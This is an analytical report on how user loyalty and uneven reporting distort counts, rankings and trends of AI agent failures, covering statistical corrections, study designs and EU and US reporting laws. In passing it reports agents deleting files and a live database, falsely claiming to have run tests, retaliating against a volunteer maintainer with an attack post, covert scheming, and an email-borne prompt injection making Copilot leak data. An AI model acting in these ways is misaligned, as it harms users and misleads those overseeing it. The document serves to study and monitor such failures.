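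Publicity probably affects reports of agent failures too, though not in the same way for every failure. Expecting an agent to delete a folder can't make it happen, whereas expecting nausea can make people feel sick. A widely shared post about deleted files would mostly prompt users to check their own files or mention an old loss. A rumour that a model has become less intelligent is more like the news about the antidepressant, because users who believe it may start to notice mistakes they would have ignored before.

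Unreported agent failures are easier to find than unreported drug reactions because many agents keep detailed logs. Researchers have to examine patients or search medical notes to find drug reactions, while an agent's log may already list every command it ran. With users' permission, a company could check a random sample of sessions for failures and see how many the users had reported, much as the studies in Hazell and Shakir's review did with drug reactions.

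Logs can show some failures, such as a false claim to have run tests, more clearly than others. A broken leg is an injury whatever the driver intended, but whether deleting 200 photographs was a failure depends on whether the user wanted to keep them, which a log of the deletions doesn't show. To find out, someone has to read the user's instructions and may still need to ask the user.

Access to data is also uneven, as it is with cars. A company that runs an agent on its own servers can see far more of what the agent does than the maker of a model that people download and run at home. If both published every failure they knew about, the company running the agent could look worse simply because it had better records.

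No law yet requires reporting on agents as broadly as the crash reporting order does for vehicles. Mengesha and colleagues treat drug registries and vehicle crash filings as the strongest kind of evidence for monitoring harm, but found in May 2026 that duties to report AI incidents were narrow. The EU's AI Act covers serious incidents involving high-risk systems and the most powerful general-purpose models, but doesn't require authorities to combine or publish the reports. The laws in California and New York cover only a handful of leading developers and the most serious events. None of these laws would require a report when an agent deletes the files in a hobbyist's folder.

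Many agent failures also have no outside witness comparable to a doctor, a police officer or a neighbour whose house is hit by a car. A doctor will treat a patient whose skin is peeling even if the patient doesn't blame the drug, and a Tesla owner's loyalty can do little to hide a fatal crash. If an agent overwrites the only draft of a novel, the writer may be the only person who ever knows, so loyalty to the agent could easily be enough to keep the loss hidden.

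## How uneven reporting changes counts, rankings and trends

People usually count reports of agent failures to learn how often agents fail, which agent fails most, or whether agents are getting worse. If loyal users report a smaller or larger share of the failures they encounter than other users do, people can draw wrong conclusions about all three from the count, even if every report is true.

### From failures to reports

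The number of reports to expect about a tool is the product of three quantities:

expected reports = exposure × failure rate × reporting probability

Exposure here is the number of sessions, and the failure rate is the share of sessions in which the agent fails. The reporting probability covers all the filters between a failure and a report, including whether the user noticed the failure. If an agent fails in 2 percent of 100,000 sessions and users report 1 percent of the failures, there will be 20 reports. An agent that fails in 0.2 percent of 100,000 sessions will also have 20 reports if its users report 10 percent of the failures, so the number of reports alone isn't enough to tell which agent fails more often.

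With two groups of users, loyal (L) and other (O), the equation becomes:

expected reports = (exposure<sub>L</sub> × failure rate<sub>L</sub> × reporting probability<sub>L</sub>) + (exposure<sub>O</sub> × failure rate<sub>O</sub> × reporting probability<sub>O</sub>)

All three quantities can differ between the groups. For example, loyal users might have fewer failures per session because they have had more practice, or more because they give the agent harder work. If loyal users experience a share *s* of the tool's failures, its average reporting probability is *s* × p<sub>L</sub> + (1 − *s*) × p<sub>O</sub>, where p<sub>L</sub> and p<sub>O</sub> are the reporting probabilities for loyal users and other users.

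### When the safer tool looks worse

All the numbers in this example are invented. Tools A and B each have 100,000 sessions. A fails in 2 percent of them and B in 1.5 percent, so B is safer. Loyal users experience 70 percent of A's failures but only 20 percent of B's:

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| Failures experienced by loyal users | 1,400 | 300 |
| Failures experienced by other users | 600 | 1,200 |
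| Reports if loyal users report 1% and others 3% | 14 + 18 = 32 | 3 + 36 = 39 |
| Reports if loyal users report 3% and others 1% | 42 + 6 = 48 | 9 + 12 = 21 |

If tools A and B have the same number of sessions but A's users are more loyal and report a smaller share of failures, B can get more reports than A even though it fails less often. Dividing reports by sessions doesn't change the ranking, because both tools have the same number of sessions.

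If loyal users complain more, as Hirschman's argument predicts, the ranking is right but the gap between A and B is exaggerated. A has a third more failures than B but more than twice as many reports. Correcting the numbers requires knowing both the direction and the size of the effect.

A weaker effect than the one in this example could also reverse the ranking. With these tools, B looks worse whenever loyal users report less than about 55 percent as often as other users. The table gives averages, and the actual numbers would vary by chance. If the reports are independent of one another, A would still get more reports than B about one time in five.

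### When a trend comes from the users

Now suppose A's developer makes an unpopular change, such as a price rise, that doesn't affect how the agent works. Many users lose their loyalty but keep using the tool, so the share of failures that happen to loyal users falls from 70 to 40 percent. The 2,000 failures now produce 44 reports, 8 from loyal users and 36 from the others. That is 38 percent more reports than before, and an outsider could easily conclude that the agent had become less reliable. If loyal users are instead the ones who report more, the same change makes reports fall from 48 to 36, and the agent appears to have improved.

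The result is different if the disappointed users leave. If enough of them go to bring the loyal share of failures down to 40 percent, A has 1,000 failures left, 400 of them among loyal users. In the version where loyal users report less, reports drop from 32 to 22, but sessions halve, so reports per session rise by 38 percent.

### When the bias cancels

Underreporting doesn't distort a comparison between two tools if their average reporting probabilities are the same. If loyal users experienced 70 percent of the failures of both A and B, and reported 1 percent of those, A would get 32 reports and B 24, which matches the true ratio of their failures. A stable bias also cancels out when someone compares one tool with itself over time. If A's loyal share stayed at 70 percent and its failure rate halved, its reports would also halve. Mengesha and colleagues make this argument for comparing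 periods instead of relying on absolute numbers, provided the measurement method stays the same.

The bias distorts rankings if the tools attract different kinds of users, and trends if something changes how willing people are to report, such as a price rise, a simpler form or a famous accident. It can also distort comparisons between kinds of failure. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared AI incidents with companies' filings to the US securities regulator. The filings disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67 percent of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2 percent of harms to society, such as damage to the news media. Companies have different motives from users, but users may be just as selective about what they report.

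Loyalty can distort a comparison between tools only up to a limit. In the example, a tool's average reporting probability lies between 1 and 3 percent, whatever its mix of users, so loyalty can make the ratio of two tools' report counts at most three times too high or too low.

### Separating harm from exposure

Even if the probability that a failure is reported never changed, the number of reports could rise just because people were using agents more. To separate growth in harm from growth in use, Mengesha and colleagues divide estimated harm by estimated use.

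They tried this on conversations in which Americans told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Exposure was the number of these conversations, and harm was the number in which the chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them. They combined figures from OpenAI with estimates of how many Americans use chatbots:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times as many |
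| Matching entries in the OECD's monitor | 8 | 77 | Nearly 10 times as many |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | About 1.7 times as many |
| Estimated conversations about self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |

Estimated harm from chatbots increased, but the estimated share of conversations that went badly fell from about 60 to 33 percent. The database entries, by contrast, suggest that chatbots were getting much more dangerous. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles from the OECD's entries, they had one case from 2024 and three from 2025.

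The estimates are rough and assume that every company's chatbot behaves like ChatGPT. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for uncertainty in the figures, they found only a 59 percent chance that exposure had risen while harm per conversation had fallen. Another 32 percent of their simulations were inconclusive.

Dividing reports by exposure gives the failure rate multiplied by the probability that a failure is reported, so the result can fall because agents have improved or because users have stopped reporting. This affects the most optimistic figures about AI in general. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) combines incident reports, lawsuits and company data into one index and several measures of AI use into another. Between 2023 and 2025 the incident index grew almost fourfold and the usage index about nineteenfold, so incidents per unit of use fell by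 about 80 percent.

The decline doesn't depend on any one source. The researchers recalculated the ratio 45 times, leaving out one or two datasets each time, and it fell in 44 of them. But these checks can't show whether people became less likely to report failures. If AI users had reported a fifth as large a share of their failures in 2025 as in 2023, the ratio would have fallen just as much even if AI were no more reliable. Trout and colleagues suspect that underreporting to the AI Incident Database is growing, because individual incidents attract less coverage as AI becomes routine.

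Some data don't depend much on users' willingness to report. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's content moderation figures grew by a factor of 5.1 while messages to ChatGPT grew by a factor of 5.8, so moderation per message fell by only about 12 percent. This drop may not match the change in actual violations, because a company that gets better at detecting violations will record more of them. The figures also cover forbidden content rather than agent failures such as deleted files.

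The OECD observes that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Using the share adjusts for journalists' growing interest in AI, but not for growth in its use. The share could also fall just because newspapers published more stories about AI companies' profits.

### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

The most ambitious attempt to track misbehaviour through users' posts comes from Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank. They looked for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that users or developers didn't intend, and for related behaviour, such as openly ignoring an instruction. Their incidents therefore overlap with agent failures but include some involving chatbots and exclude ordinary mistakes.

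They searched X for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting deception or shock, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. They then narrowed the results in several steps:

1. The search found 3,391,950 posts.
2. A cheap language model removed posts that were clearly irrelevant and kept borderline ones, leaving 183,420.
3. A stronger model scored each remaining post from 0 to 9 for the strength of its evidence. The 895 that the researchers kept scored at least 5, which required a transcript or screenshot that an ordinary error didn't explain equally well.
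4. The researchers merged posts about the same event, leaving 698 incidents.

In a test on 52 posts, the model's agreement with the human consensus was 0.77, where 1 is perfect. This was slightly better than the agreement between the two human reviewers (0.70). But 516 of the 698 incidents scored exactly 5, so a slightly stricter threshold would have removed most of the incidents.

The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. The researchers used two other counts to check whether people were simply talking more about AI problems. Posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold, and posts that combined AI with a negative reaction 1.3-fold, so growing complaints about AI are unlikely to explain the whole increase. Merging duplicates also keeps one famous incident from being counted repeatedly, although it can still prompt other users to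 post about their own.

Neither comparison accounts for how much people used agents. Companies released several more capable agents during those five months, and people probably gave agents more work. Users may also have learned that a screenshot makes a complaint more convincing. If agent use tripled and users became 63 percent more likely to post good evidence of a failure (both invented figures), recorded incidents would rise 4.9-fold with no change in the failure rate. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish a change in the models' behaviour from wider use and changes in reporting.

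A fall in loyalty is unlikely to explain the rise by itself. For it to do so, other users would have to report failures at least 4.9 times as often as loyal users, and a large share of users would have to stop being loyal within five months. A fall in loyalty could still have contributed, but nobody measured how loyalty changed.

The researchers think there is substantial underreporting even on X, where technology professionals and AI enthusiasts are overrepresented. They also expect their collection to favour dramatic behaviour. They believe the true rate is almost certainly higher than the rate in their data, but say nobody can tell how much higher without developers' internal monitoring data.

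### The July surge

The Centre continues to collect incidents from X through its Loss of Control Observatory. The Observatory recorded 306 in July 2026, up from 158 in June, and 1,664 so far in 2026, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). Eastern Eye (2026) reported that software developers posted most of this year's cases.

The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) presents July as a record, but Shaffer Shane and colleagues had counted 319 incidents from 9 February to 12 March, or 10.0 a day, compared with 9.9 a day in July. The observatory may have changed its search or scoring since then, which would make the two figures incomparable. Part of July's increase was also a return to normal after an unusually quiet June. The total of 1,664 incidents averages more than 200 a month, whether it runs to the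 end of July or to late August.

Publicity may also have contributed to the increase. On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed a break-in. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* describes it as one of several cases of models escaping from internal tests. Developers also complained that month that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted files. These stories may have prompted other users to post about failures they had experienced, including old ones. But the new model may also have deleted more files than earlier ones, in which case some of the increase was real.

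The observatory could investigate this by recording when each failure happened as well as when the user posted about it. If many of the posts from late July described failures from May, publicity would be a likely explanation. A jump in reports of failures from that week would be less conclusive, because publicity can also encourage people to report new failures.

One count can also become an entry in another. On 29 August the OECD added *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) to its monitor, based on news of the observatory's July figures. That single entry represents more than 300 events, some of which may also have their own entries.

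*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reported that the AI Incident Database added 148 incidents from May to July, fewer than half as many as the observatory found on X in July alone. The database should have the higher count because it covers all kinds of AI harm. But it relies heavily on news stories, and incidents can take months to reach it. Someone using the database to follow agent failures might have missed July's surge entirely, while someone following X might have overestimated it.

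### How the source of a report creates a pattern

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) show in *The Agent Incident Registry* that even a carefully checked collection can mislead. They gathered 602 accounts of incidents involving AI agents and related systems from 17 kinds of source, merged duplicates and kept 487 records. In 336 of these, a system based on generative AI took the action itself. They separated actual harm, such as the Replit agent deleting a live database, from demonstrations of what could happen. For example, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, but nobody documented harm to a customer.

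Actual harm occurred in 81 of the 336 cases, or 24 percent. That share mostly reflects how the incidents became public, not the chance that an agent failure hurts someone. In the full catalogue, 87 of the 92 failures without an attacker caused harm, as did 92 of the 110 attacks or attempted attacks observed in real use. Only five of the 285 records from security researchers' demonstrations or responsible disclosure of flaws involved harm. If researchers publish more demonstrations next year, the harmful share will fall even if agents do just as much damage.

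The same problem makes autonomy look more dangerous than the data can establish:

| How independently the system acted | Records | Share from demonstrations and responsible disclosures | Share with actual harm | Share with harm after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 92% | 8% | 42% |
| Needed approval for important actions | 25 | 92% | 8% | 41% |
| Partly autonomous | 169 | 69% | 24% | 34% |
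| Fully autonomous | 59 | 44% | 54% | 45% |

The share of records with harm rises from 8 percent for assistants to 54 percent for fully autonomous systems. But researchers supplied most of the records about assistants, and their demonstrations rarely hurt anyone. In the last column, Kumar and colleagues use the full catalogue and give every group the same mix of disclosure types, and the steady rise disappears. This suggests that the raw pattern is poor evidence that autonomy is dangerous. It doesn't prove that autonomy is harmless, because the adjustment relies on very few harmful cases for systems that needed approval.

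A single prolific source can also change the results. Removing one security researcher's website raises the share of records with harm from 24 to 31 percent, and removing the ten largest sources raises it to 40 percent. The researchers therefore warn against using the registry to estimate failure rates or rank vendors. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which could have influenced what they collected and how they classified it.

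The registry doesn't record users' loyalty, but loyalty could affect it by changing who reports failures. Security researchers have little reason to hide the flaws they find, whereas a loyal user may not report that an agent deleted a folder. If half of the 92 failures without an attacker had stayed private, the share of entries involving harm in the full catalogue would have been about 32 percent instead of 38.

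### What holds when reporting rates are unknown

One good report is enough to show that a behaviour occurs. Shaffer Shane and colleagues gave their highest score to an agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the code, the agent published a blog post attacking him. Shambaugh wrote about the attack himself, so its disclosure didn't depend on the owner's willingness to report it. The owner later shared the agent's instructions, which hadn't explicitly told it to behave like this. The case shows that an agent can retaliate against someone outside a laboratory test, but not how often this happens.

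Reports can also show what developers have forgotten to test. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 safety tests in which an attacker always hides instructions in material that the agent reads. The registry's 92 failures without an attacker show that these tests miss an important kind of problem. They would show this even if users had reported only one such failure in a thousand.

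A count of verified, distinct incidents also gives a minimum for the true total. If 306 incidents in July were genuine, at least 306 occurred. The minimum is less certain when the evidence is screenshots, because some may be fake or leave out an instruction that explains what the agent did.

Very large differences in report counts can also still show which tool fails more often. Suppose two agents have the same exposure, and failures of one are on average at most three times as likely to be reported as failures of the other. If one has 400 reports and the other 40, the first must have failed at least 3.3 times as often, leaving chance aside. If the counts are 48 and 21, either could be the less reliable one. Nobody knows whether three is a realistic limit for agents. In the drug reaction studies, reporting rates differed ninefold even across the middle half of the studies, so only a gap of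 more than nine to one would have reliably shown which drug caused more reactions.

A lack of reports is weak evidence that a failure is rare. If users independently report 1 percent of failures, there is a 37 percent chance that 100 failures will produce no reports. After 500 failures, the chance is less than 1 percent, so someone should eventually report a common problem. But if the failure affects only devoted users, who report one in a thousand, there is still a 61 percent chance that 500 failures will produce no reports.

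## Monitoring agents when some users stay silent

If some users never report failures, a better database of reports won't reveal those failures. Someone has to look for them without waiting for a report, or ask users who wouldn't have volunteered one. Every method misses some failures, and each costs money, takes users' time or reduces their privacy.

The people who monitor AI systems don't yet have a standard way to do it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), collects their complaints, drawing on 87 papers and three workshops NIST held in 2025. Workshop attendees said that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, that organisations have little incentive to report incidents, and that people should think harder about what telemetry can show. They also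 asked repeatedly for guidance on methods. The report lists problems but doesn't test solutions.

### Reviewing sessions at random

The most thorough remedy is for the company that runs an agent to check the logs of randomly chosen sessions for failures. This can reveal failures that users missed, excused or kept quiet about, because users' opinions don't affect which sessions the company checks.

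Checking 100,000 sessions by hand, at five minutes each, would take more than 8,000 hours, but a language model could do most of the reading. It would compare the user's instructions and the agent's claims with the commands the agent ran and flag any mismatch, such as a claim to have run tests when the log contains no test. People would then check the flagged sessions, along with some of the others to learn what the model misses. If the model flags 2,000 sessions and people find five failures in 1,000 of the remaining 98,000, the model probably missed about 490 failures (5 × 98), though an estimate based on five cases could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

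The logs also have to contain the right information. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and records of the tools an agent used, and give them to investigators on request. In one of their examples, a customer support agent usually looks up a customer's past orders but sometimes gives generic advice instead, because the ordering system limits the number of requests. The customer sees an unhelpful answer, and the reason appears only in the logs. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, would also record what an agent reads from and writes to its memory and which tasks it hands to other agents. Their focus is attacks on agents, but the same records would help explain ordinary failures.

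AI companies already do parts of this. Anthropic, for example, has used language models to grade conversations with Claude. Its Clio tool looks for patterns in how people use Claude, but Rao and colleagues note that it can't establish for certain what a user intended. Anthropic and OpenAI also collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which depend on the user's opinion. But no company appears to have published how many of the failures in a random sample of sessions had been reported by its users. Outsiders would need that figure to correct public counts.

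Privacy is the biggest obstacle to publishing more. An agent's logs can include its user's email, files and passwords. Rao and colleagues cite warnings that companies can't legally share personal data in logs without consent, and that promises to business customers may also rule out sharing. Removing names may not be enough, because timestamps and details of an agent's activities can identify the user. A company can publish totals instead, but then outsiders can't check whether a particular session contained a failure.

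Asking users for permission to review their sessions could introduce a new bias, since fans of a company may be more willing to agree. Comparing loyal users with others also creates a privacy problem, because someone has to record how attached each customer is. A company could use that information to work out who would accept a price rise. To prevent this, an outside research group could hold the questionnaire answers about loyalty and give the company only group totals.

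Random review also can't cover agents that people run on their own computers unless those people send in their logs. Employers similarly can't see how staff use AI through personal accounts, a problem that came up at NIST's workshops.

### Asking people who wouldn't have volunteered

A company can ask randomly chosen users a short question at the end of a session, such as "Did the agent do anything you hadn't asked for?" This reveals failures that users noticed but wouldn't have bothered to report. Users can answer without deciding who was at fault, but their answers can't reveal failures they missed.

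Choosing users at random isn't enough if most of them ignore the question. One attendee at NIST's workshops expected pop-up surveys to be ignored, or answered only "by people who are unhappy". Suppose a company asks 10,000 users whether the agent did something they hadn't asked for, and 100 of the 500 who answer say yes. That is 20 percent of the answers, but the true share among all 10,000 could be anywhere from 1 percent, if none of the other 9,500 had the same experience, to 96 percent, if they all did. If 6,000 users answered and 20 percent still said yes, the range would narrow to between 12 and 52 percent.

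The company could raise the response rate by paying people, asking rarely and reminding those who don't answer. It should also publish the response rate. If loyal users are the ones who dismiss the question, a survey with few answers will have the same gap as the public record.

Longer surveys can jog people's memories with concrete examples, as Mittal and colleagues' survey did. For each type of failure, a language model wrote three scenarios of about 150 words, which the researchers checked for accuracy. The scenarios described what the agent did without naming the failure. Participants received $25, and half of them took more than 42 minutes, although each rated only five types. At that price, surveying 2,000 users would cost $50,000, excluding staff time, and busy people might still decline. Mittal and colleagues invited 120 people, and 73 completed the survey.

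Examples can also prompt people to report things that didn't happen, because a vivid story about deleted files may make a vague memory seem clearer than it is. A researcher could check for this by asking about a failure that the participants' agent couldn't have caused, such as sending an email when it had no access to their email. If 5 percent of people report it, similar percentages for other failures are weak evidence that those failures happened.

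### Recording the event before the blame

Users who blame themselves may close a form that starts by asking them to choose between "bug" and "other" or explain how the AI malfunctioned. To keep these users, the form could ask questions in this order:

1. What did you ask the agent to do?
2. What did it do?
3. What changed or was lost, and could you restore it?
4. Had you turned off any approval requests?
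5. What do you think went wrong?

The software could offer to attach the relevant part of the log, which would save the user time and correct mistakes in their account. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that there may be no single true version of an incident between a person and an agent, so it helps to keep the user's description separate from the log. The experts they consulted also warned that reports could leak data and that attackers could target the reporting system. Users should therefore be able to see what they are sending and remove anything private.

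A form like this will attract more reports of users' own mistakes, which staff will have to sort. It also won't reach people who never open it. The software could offer the form when someone stops the agent or undoes a large change, though users would start dismissing it if it appeared too often.

Nobody seems to have tested whether the order of the questions affects reports of agent failures. A company could easily test this by giving half the people who open the form a version that starts with questions about blame. It could then compare how many people finish each version and how many of their reports match the logs.

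### Reports from people who weren't using the agent

Some failures affect people other than the user, such as a client who receives a half-finished draft or a colleague who loses a shared file. These people usually have no attachment to the agent and haven't spent anything on it, so they may report a failure that the user would excuse.

Wei and Heim argue that a reporting system should accept reports from many kinds of people when knowledge of incidents is scattered among them. Their example is agricultural pesticides in the United States, where farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories and hospitals all belong to the network that collects and shares reports. An incident can therefore come to light even if the person who sprayed the pesticide never reports it.

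People affected by an agent's failure may not know that an agent was involved. A client, for example, can't easily tell an agent's bad draft from a careless employee's. Clients also haven't seen the instructions or the logs, so they may blame an agent that did exactly what its user asked.

The organisation that receives reports also affects who is willing to file them. Wei and Heim describe the US Aviation Safety Reporting System as the gold standard for voluntary reporting run by a body that isn't a regulator. The Federal Aviation Administration regulates the airlines but has handed the system to NASA, which can guarantee anonymity and offer some protection from liability. A similar system for agents could help employees who fear their boss. But the body running it couldn't force a company to fix anything, because organisations independent enough to be trusted with reports usually lack the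 power to punish.

### Estimating the missing failures

Once a company has reviewed a random sample of sessions, it can estimate a reporting probability for each group of users by checking what share of the failures in the sample they had reported. Dividing a group's reports by its reporting probability gives an estimate of the group's failures. For loyal (L) and other (O) users:

estimated failures = (reports<sub>L</sub> ÷ p<sub>L</sub>) + (reports<sub>O</sub> ÷ p<sub>O</sub>)

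Statisticians call this inverse probability weighting, because each report counts as one divided by the probability that someone would have made it. In this invented example, an agent has a million sessions, and the company reviews a tenth of them and finds every failure they contain:

| | Loyal users | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in the sample | 1,500 | 500 |
| Failures in the sample that users reported | 30 | 30 |
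| Reporting probability | 2% | 6% |
| Reports from all sessions | 300 | 300 |
| Failures that each report represents | 50 | About 17 |
| Estimated failures in all sessions | 15,000 | 5,000 |

The two groups sent equal numbers of reports, but the loyal users had three times as many failures.

The company could have estimated the total without the weights by multiplying the 2,000 failures it found in a tenth of the sessions by ten, which gives about 20,000. This method is also more precise. For loyal users, multiplying the 1,500 failures in the sample by ten gives a range of about 14,000 to 16,000. Weighting their reports gives a range of about 11,000 to 21,000, because their reporting probability was estimated from only 30 reports and could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 2.8 percent.

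Weights are more useful for information that the logs don't contain, such as whether the user lost a client because of a failure. Suppose 6 reports from loyal users and 12 from other users mention a lost client. The raw count is twice as high for the other users, but the weighted estimates are 300 for loyal users and 200 for the others. These estimates assume that users report such failures at the same rate as any other failure, when they probably report them more often. The company could calculate separate weights for serious failures, but each weight would then be based on even fewer reports.

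If the reviewers miss the same subtle failures that users miss, they will count too few failures in the sample, and the estimated reporting probability will be too high. The weights can also go out of date. If a famous accident doubles the share of failures that people report, last month's weights will make the agent appear to fail twice as often as it does. Weighting also can't correct for a group that never reports anything, because there are no reports to weight.

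### When two sources miss the same people

Outsiders without access to logs can try to estimate the number of failures from the overlap between two sources of reports, such as a vendor's forum and Reddit. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from counting animals. Researchers catch some fish, mark them and release them. If a tenth of the fish in a second catch have marks, the first catch probably contained about a tenth of all the fish. The formula is:

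N = n<sub>1</sub> × n<sub>2</sub> / m

Here N is the estimated total, n<sub>1</sub> and n<sub>2</sub> are the numbers in the two catches, and m is the number that appear in both. The method assumes that the catches are independent and that every fish is about equally easy to catch.

Silent users violate the second assumption. Suppose 500 of 1,000 failures happen to people who never report anything. Each of the other 500 has a 20 percent chance of appearing in the vendor's forum and, independently, a 10 percent chance of appearing on Reddit. On average, 100 failures will appear in the forum, 50 on Reddit, and 10 in both. The estimate is 100 × 50 / 10 = 500, which correctly counts the failures of people who sometimes report but omits those of silent users.

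Adding a third forum wouldn't help if the same people stay silent there too, but replacing Reddit with a random sample of logs would. If the sample contains 30 percent of all failures, regardless of who experienced them, it will have 300 of the 1,000, and about 30 of those will also be among the 100 in the vendor's forum. The estimate is then 100 × 300 / 30 = 1,000, the true total. The estimate can be correct even when one source is badly biased, as long as the other is equally likely to contain each failure.

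Two sources of user reports are also unlikely to be independent. Someone angry enough to post in the forum may post on Reddit as well. If 25 failures appeared in both places instead of 10, the estimate would fall to 200. If people who had posted in one place saw no need to post in the other, the estimate would be too high. It is also difficult to recognise that two posts describe the same event when people use different names and leave out the date, and every match researchers miss raises the estimate.

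Mengesha and colleagues recommend against giving a number when an estimate depends on experts' judgement and the highest plausible figure is more than 100 times the lowest.

### A direct test of loyalty

None of these estimates can show whether loyalty causes the silence. To test that, researchers would need to follow loyal and indifferent users of at least two rival agents and know about their failures from a source other than the users. The study could work like this:

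1. Participants agree to let the researchers examine their logs and match them with any reports they make, including posts under their usual online names.
2. Before the observation period, they answer separate questions about their attachment to the agent, what they have spent on it, and how far it is part of their identity. They also take a test of skill.
3. For two months, the researchers identify real failures in the logs and plant some harmless ones.
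4. The researchers record which failures each person notices, whom they blame and what they report, whether to the vendor or in public.

The researchers need to measure users' loyalty before any failure occurs, because a failure can change it. Someone who has just lost a folder through an agent's mistake may say they never liked the agent much, and the study would wrongly classify them as indifferent.

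A planted failure could be an agent's false claim to have checked the links in a document, or a change to a file it was told to leave alone, with the original backed up. Every group would get the same failures equally often, so differences in the work people give their agents couldn't explain the results. But planted failures have to be mild, and people may treat them differently from a deleted database, so the study also needs real failures. The researchers would have to tell participants in advance that some errors might be planted, which would probably make everybody more watchful.

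Asking people whether they noticed a failure could prompt them to report it. The researchers could therefore ask about a random half of the failures the next day and measure reporting only on the other half. The results might look like this, again with invented figures:

| Out of 1,000 failures | Indifferent users | Loyal users |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed | 600 | 500 |
| Noticed and blamed on the agent | 450 | 300 |
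| Reported | 90 | 60 |

Loyal users report a third fewer failures than other users because they notice fewer and more often excuse the agent for those they do notice. They aren't withholding reports to protect the agent, since both groups report a fifth of the failures they blame on it. An anonymous form would therefore do little to fill the gap in reports from loyal users, but reviewing a random sample of the agent's work would help find the failures they miss or excuse.

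The researchers would need about 1,200 failures in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between rates of 6 and 9 percent. In practice they would need more, because several failures experienced by one person provide less information than the same number spread over several people.

The analysis would compare people with similar skill and amounts of use. But loyal users may use an agent more and, as a result, check it less closely. Adjusting for use could then hide part of loyalty's effect, so the researchers should report the results with and without that adjustment.

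Even then, loyal users might differ from others in personality, since people who rarely complain may also be more likely to become fond of their tools. Giving each participant both agents would help. If someone reports their favourite agent's failures less often than identical failures by its rival, a general reluctance to complain can't explain the difference. The researchers should also keep contacting participants who stop using an agent, since people who leave in disgust may have the most to report.

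### What the law requires in Europe

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Mengesha and colleagues say the duty also covers deployers, the organisations that use these systems. High-risk uses include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review, so an agent that screens job applicants could count as high-risk.

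This duty has formally applied since 2 August 2026, as Pustozerova and colleagues explain, but it may not achieve much yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and toys. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, explains that technical standards and the bodies that assess products weren't ready.

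The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Those sections include the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, so it's unclear how many companies have anything to report before they apply. They also contain the duty to keep logs for at least six months. Even once that duty applies, Pustozerova and colleagues warn, six months may be too short to catch a slowly developing attack, and the law doesn't specify that logs must record an agent's tool use or memory changes.

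Companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models must still report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, because the EU didn't postpone their duties. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the AI Office alone now supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. A company whose high-risk agent runs on its own model would therefore report to the AI Office rather than a national authority.

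The EU's rules on monitoring after release require providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform, which could reduce the dependence on users. But Mengesha and colleagues note that the rules don't specify how to analyse the data. A provider could review a random sample of sessions or rely mostly on complaints.

### What the law requires in California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of frontier models, which both laws define as models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The developers must report "critical safety incidents":

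| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining, or having good reason to believe, that one occurred |
| If someone is in imminent danger | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority |
| Who receives the reports | The Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
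| First annual summary | From 2027 | From 2028 |

The threshold for an incident is very high. Under California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), incidents include loss of control of a model causing death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They also include death or injury resulting from unauthorised access to a model's internal parameters, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that greatly increases catastrophic risk. An agent that lies to its user about running tests or deletes a company's database doesn't qualify unless the consequences are enormous. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a similar definition in New York, where large developers that fail to report face penalties of up to $1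 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Members of the public can report incidents too. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes California's existing online portal for confidential reports, and New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) requires a similar channel in New York. Both laws require the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies as critical, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. An ordinary user could easily give the date and description, but explaining why the incident qualifies requires some legal knowledge, and most outsiders couldn't know whether it involved internal use.

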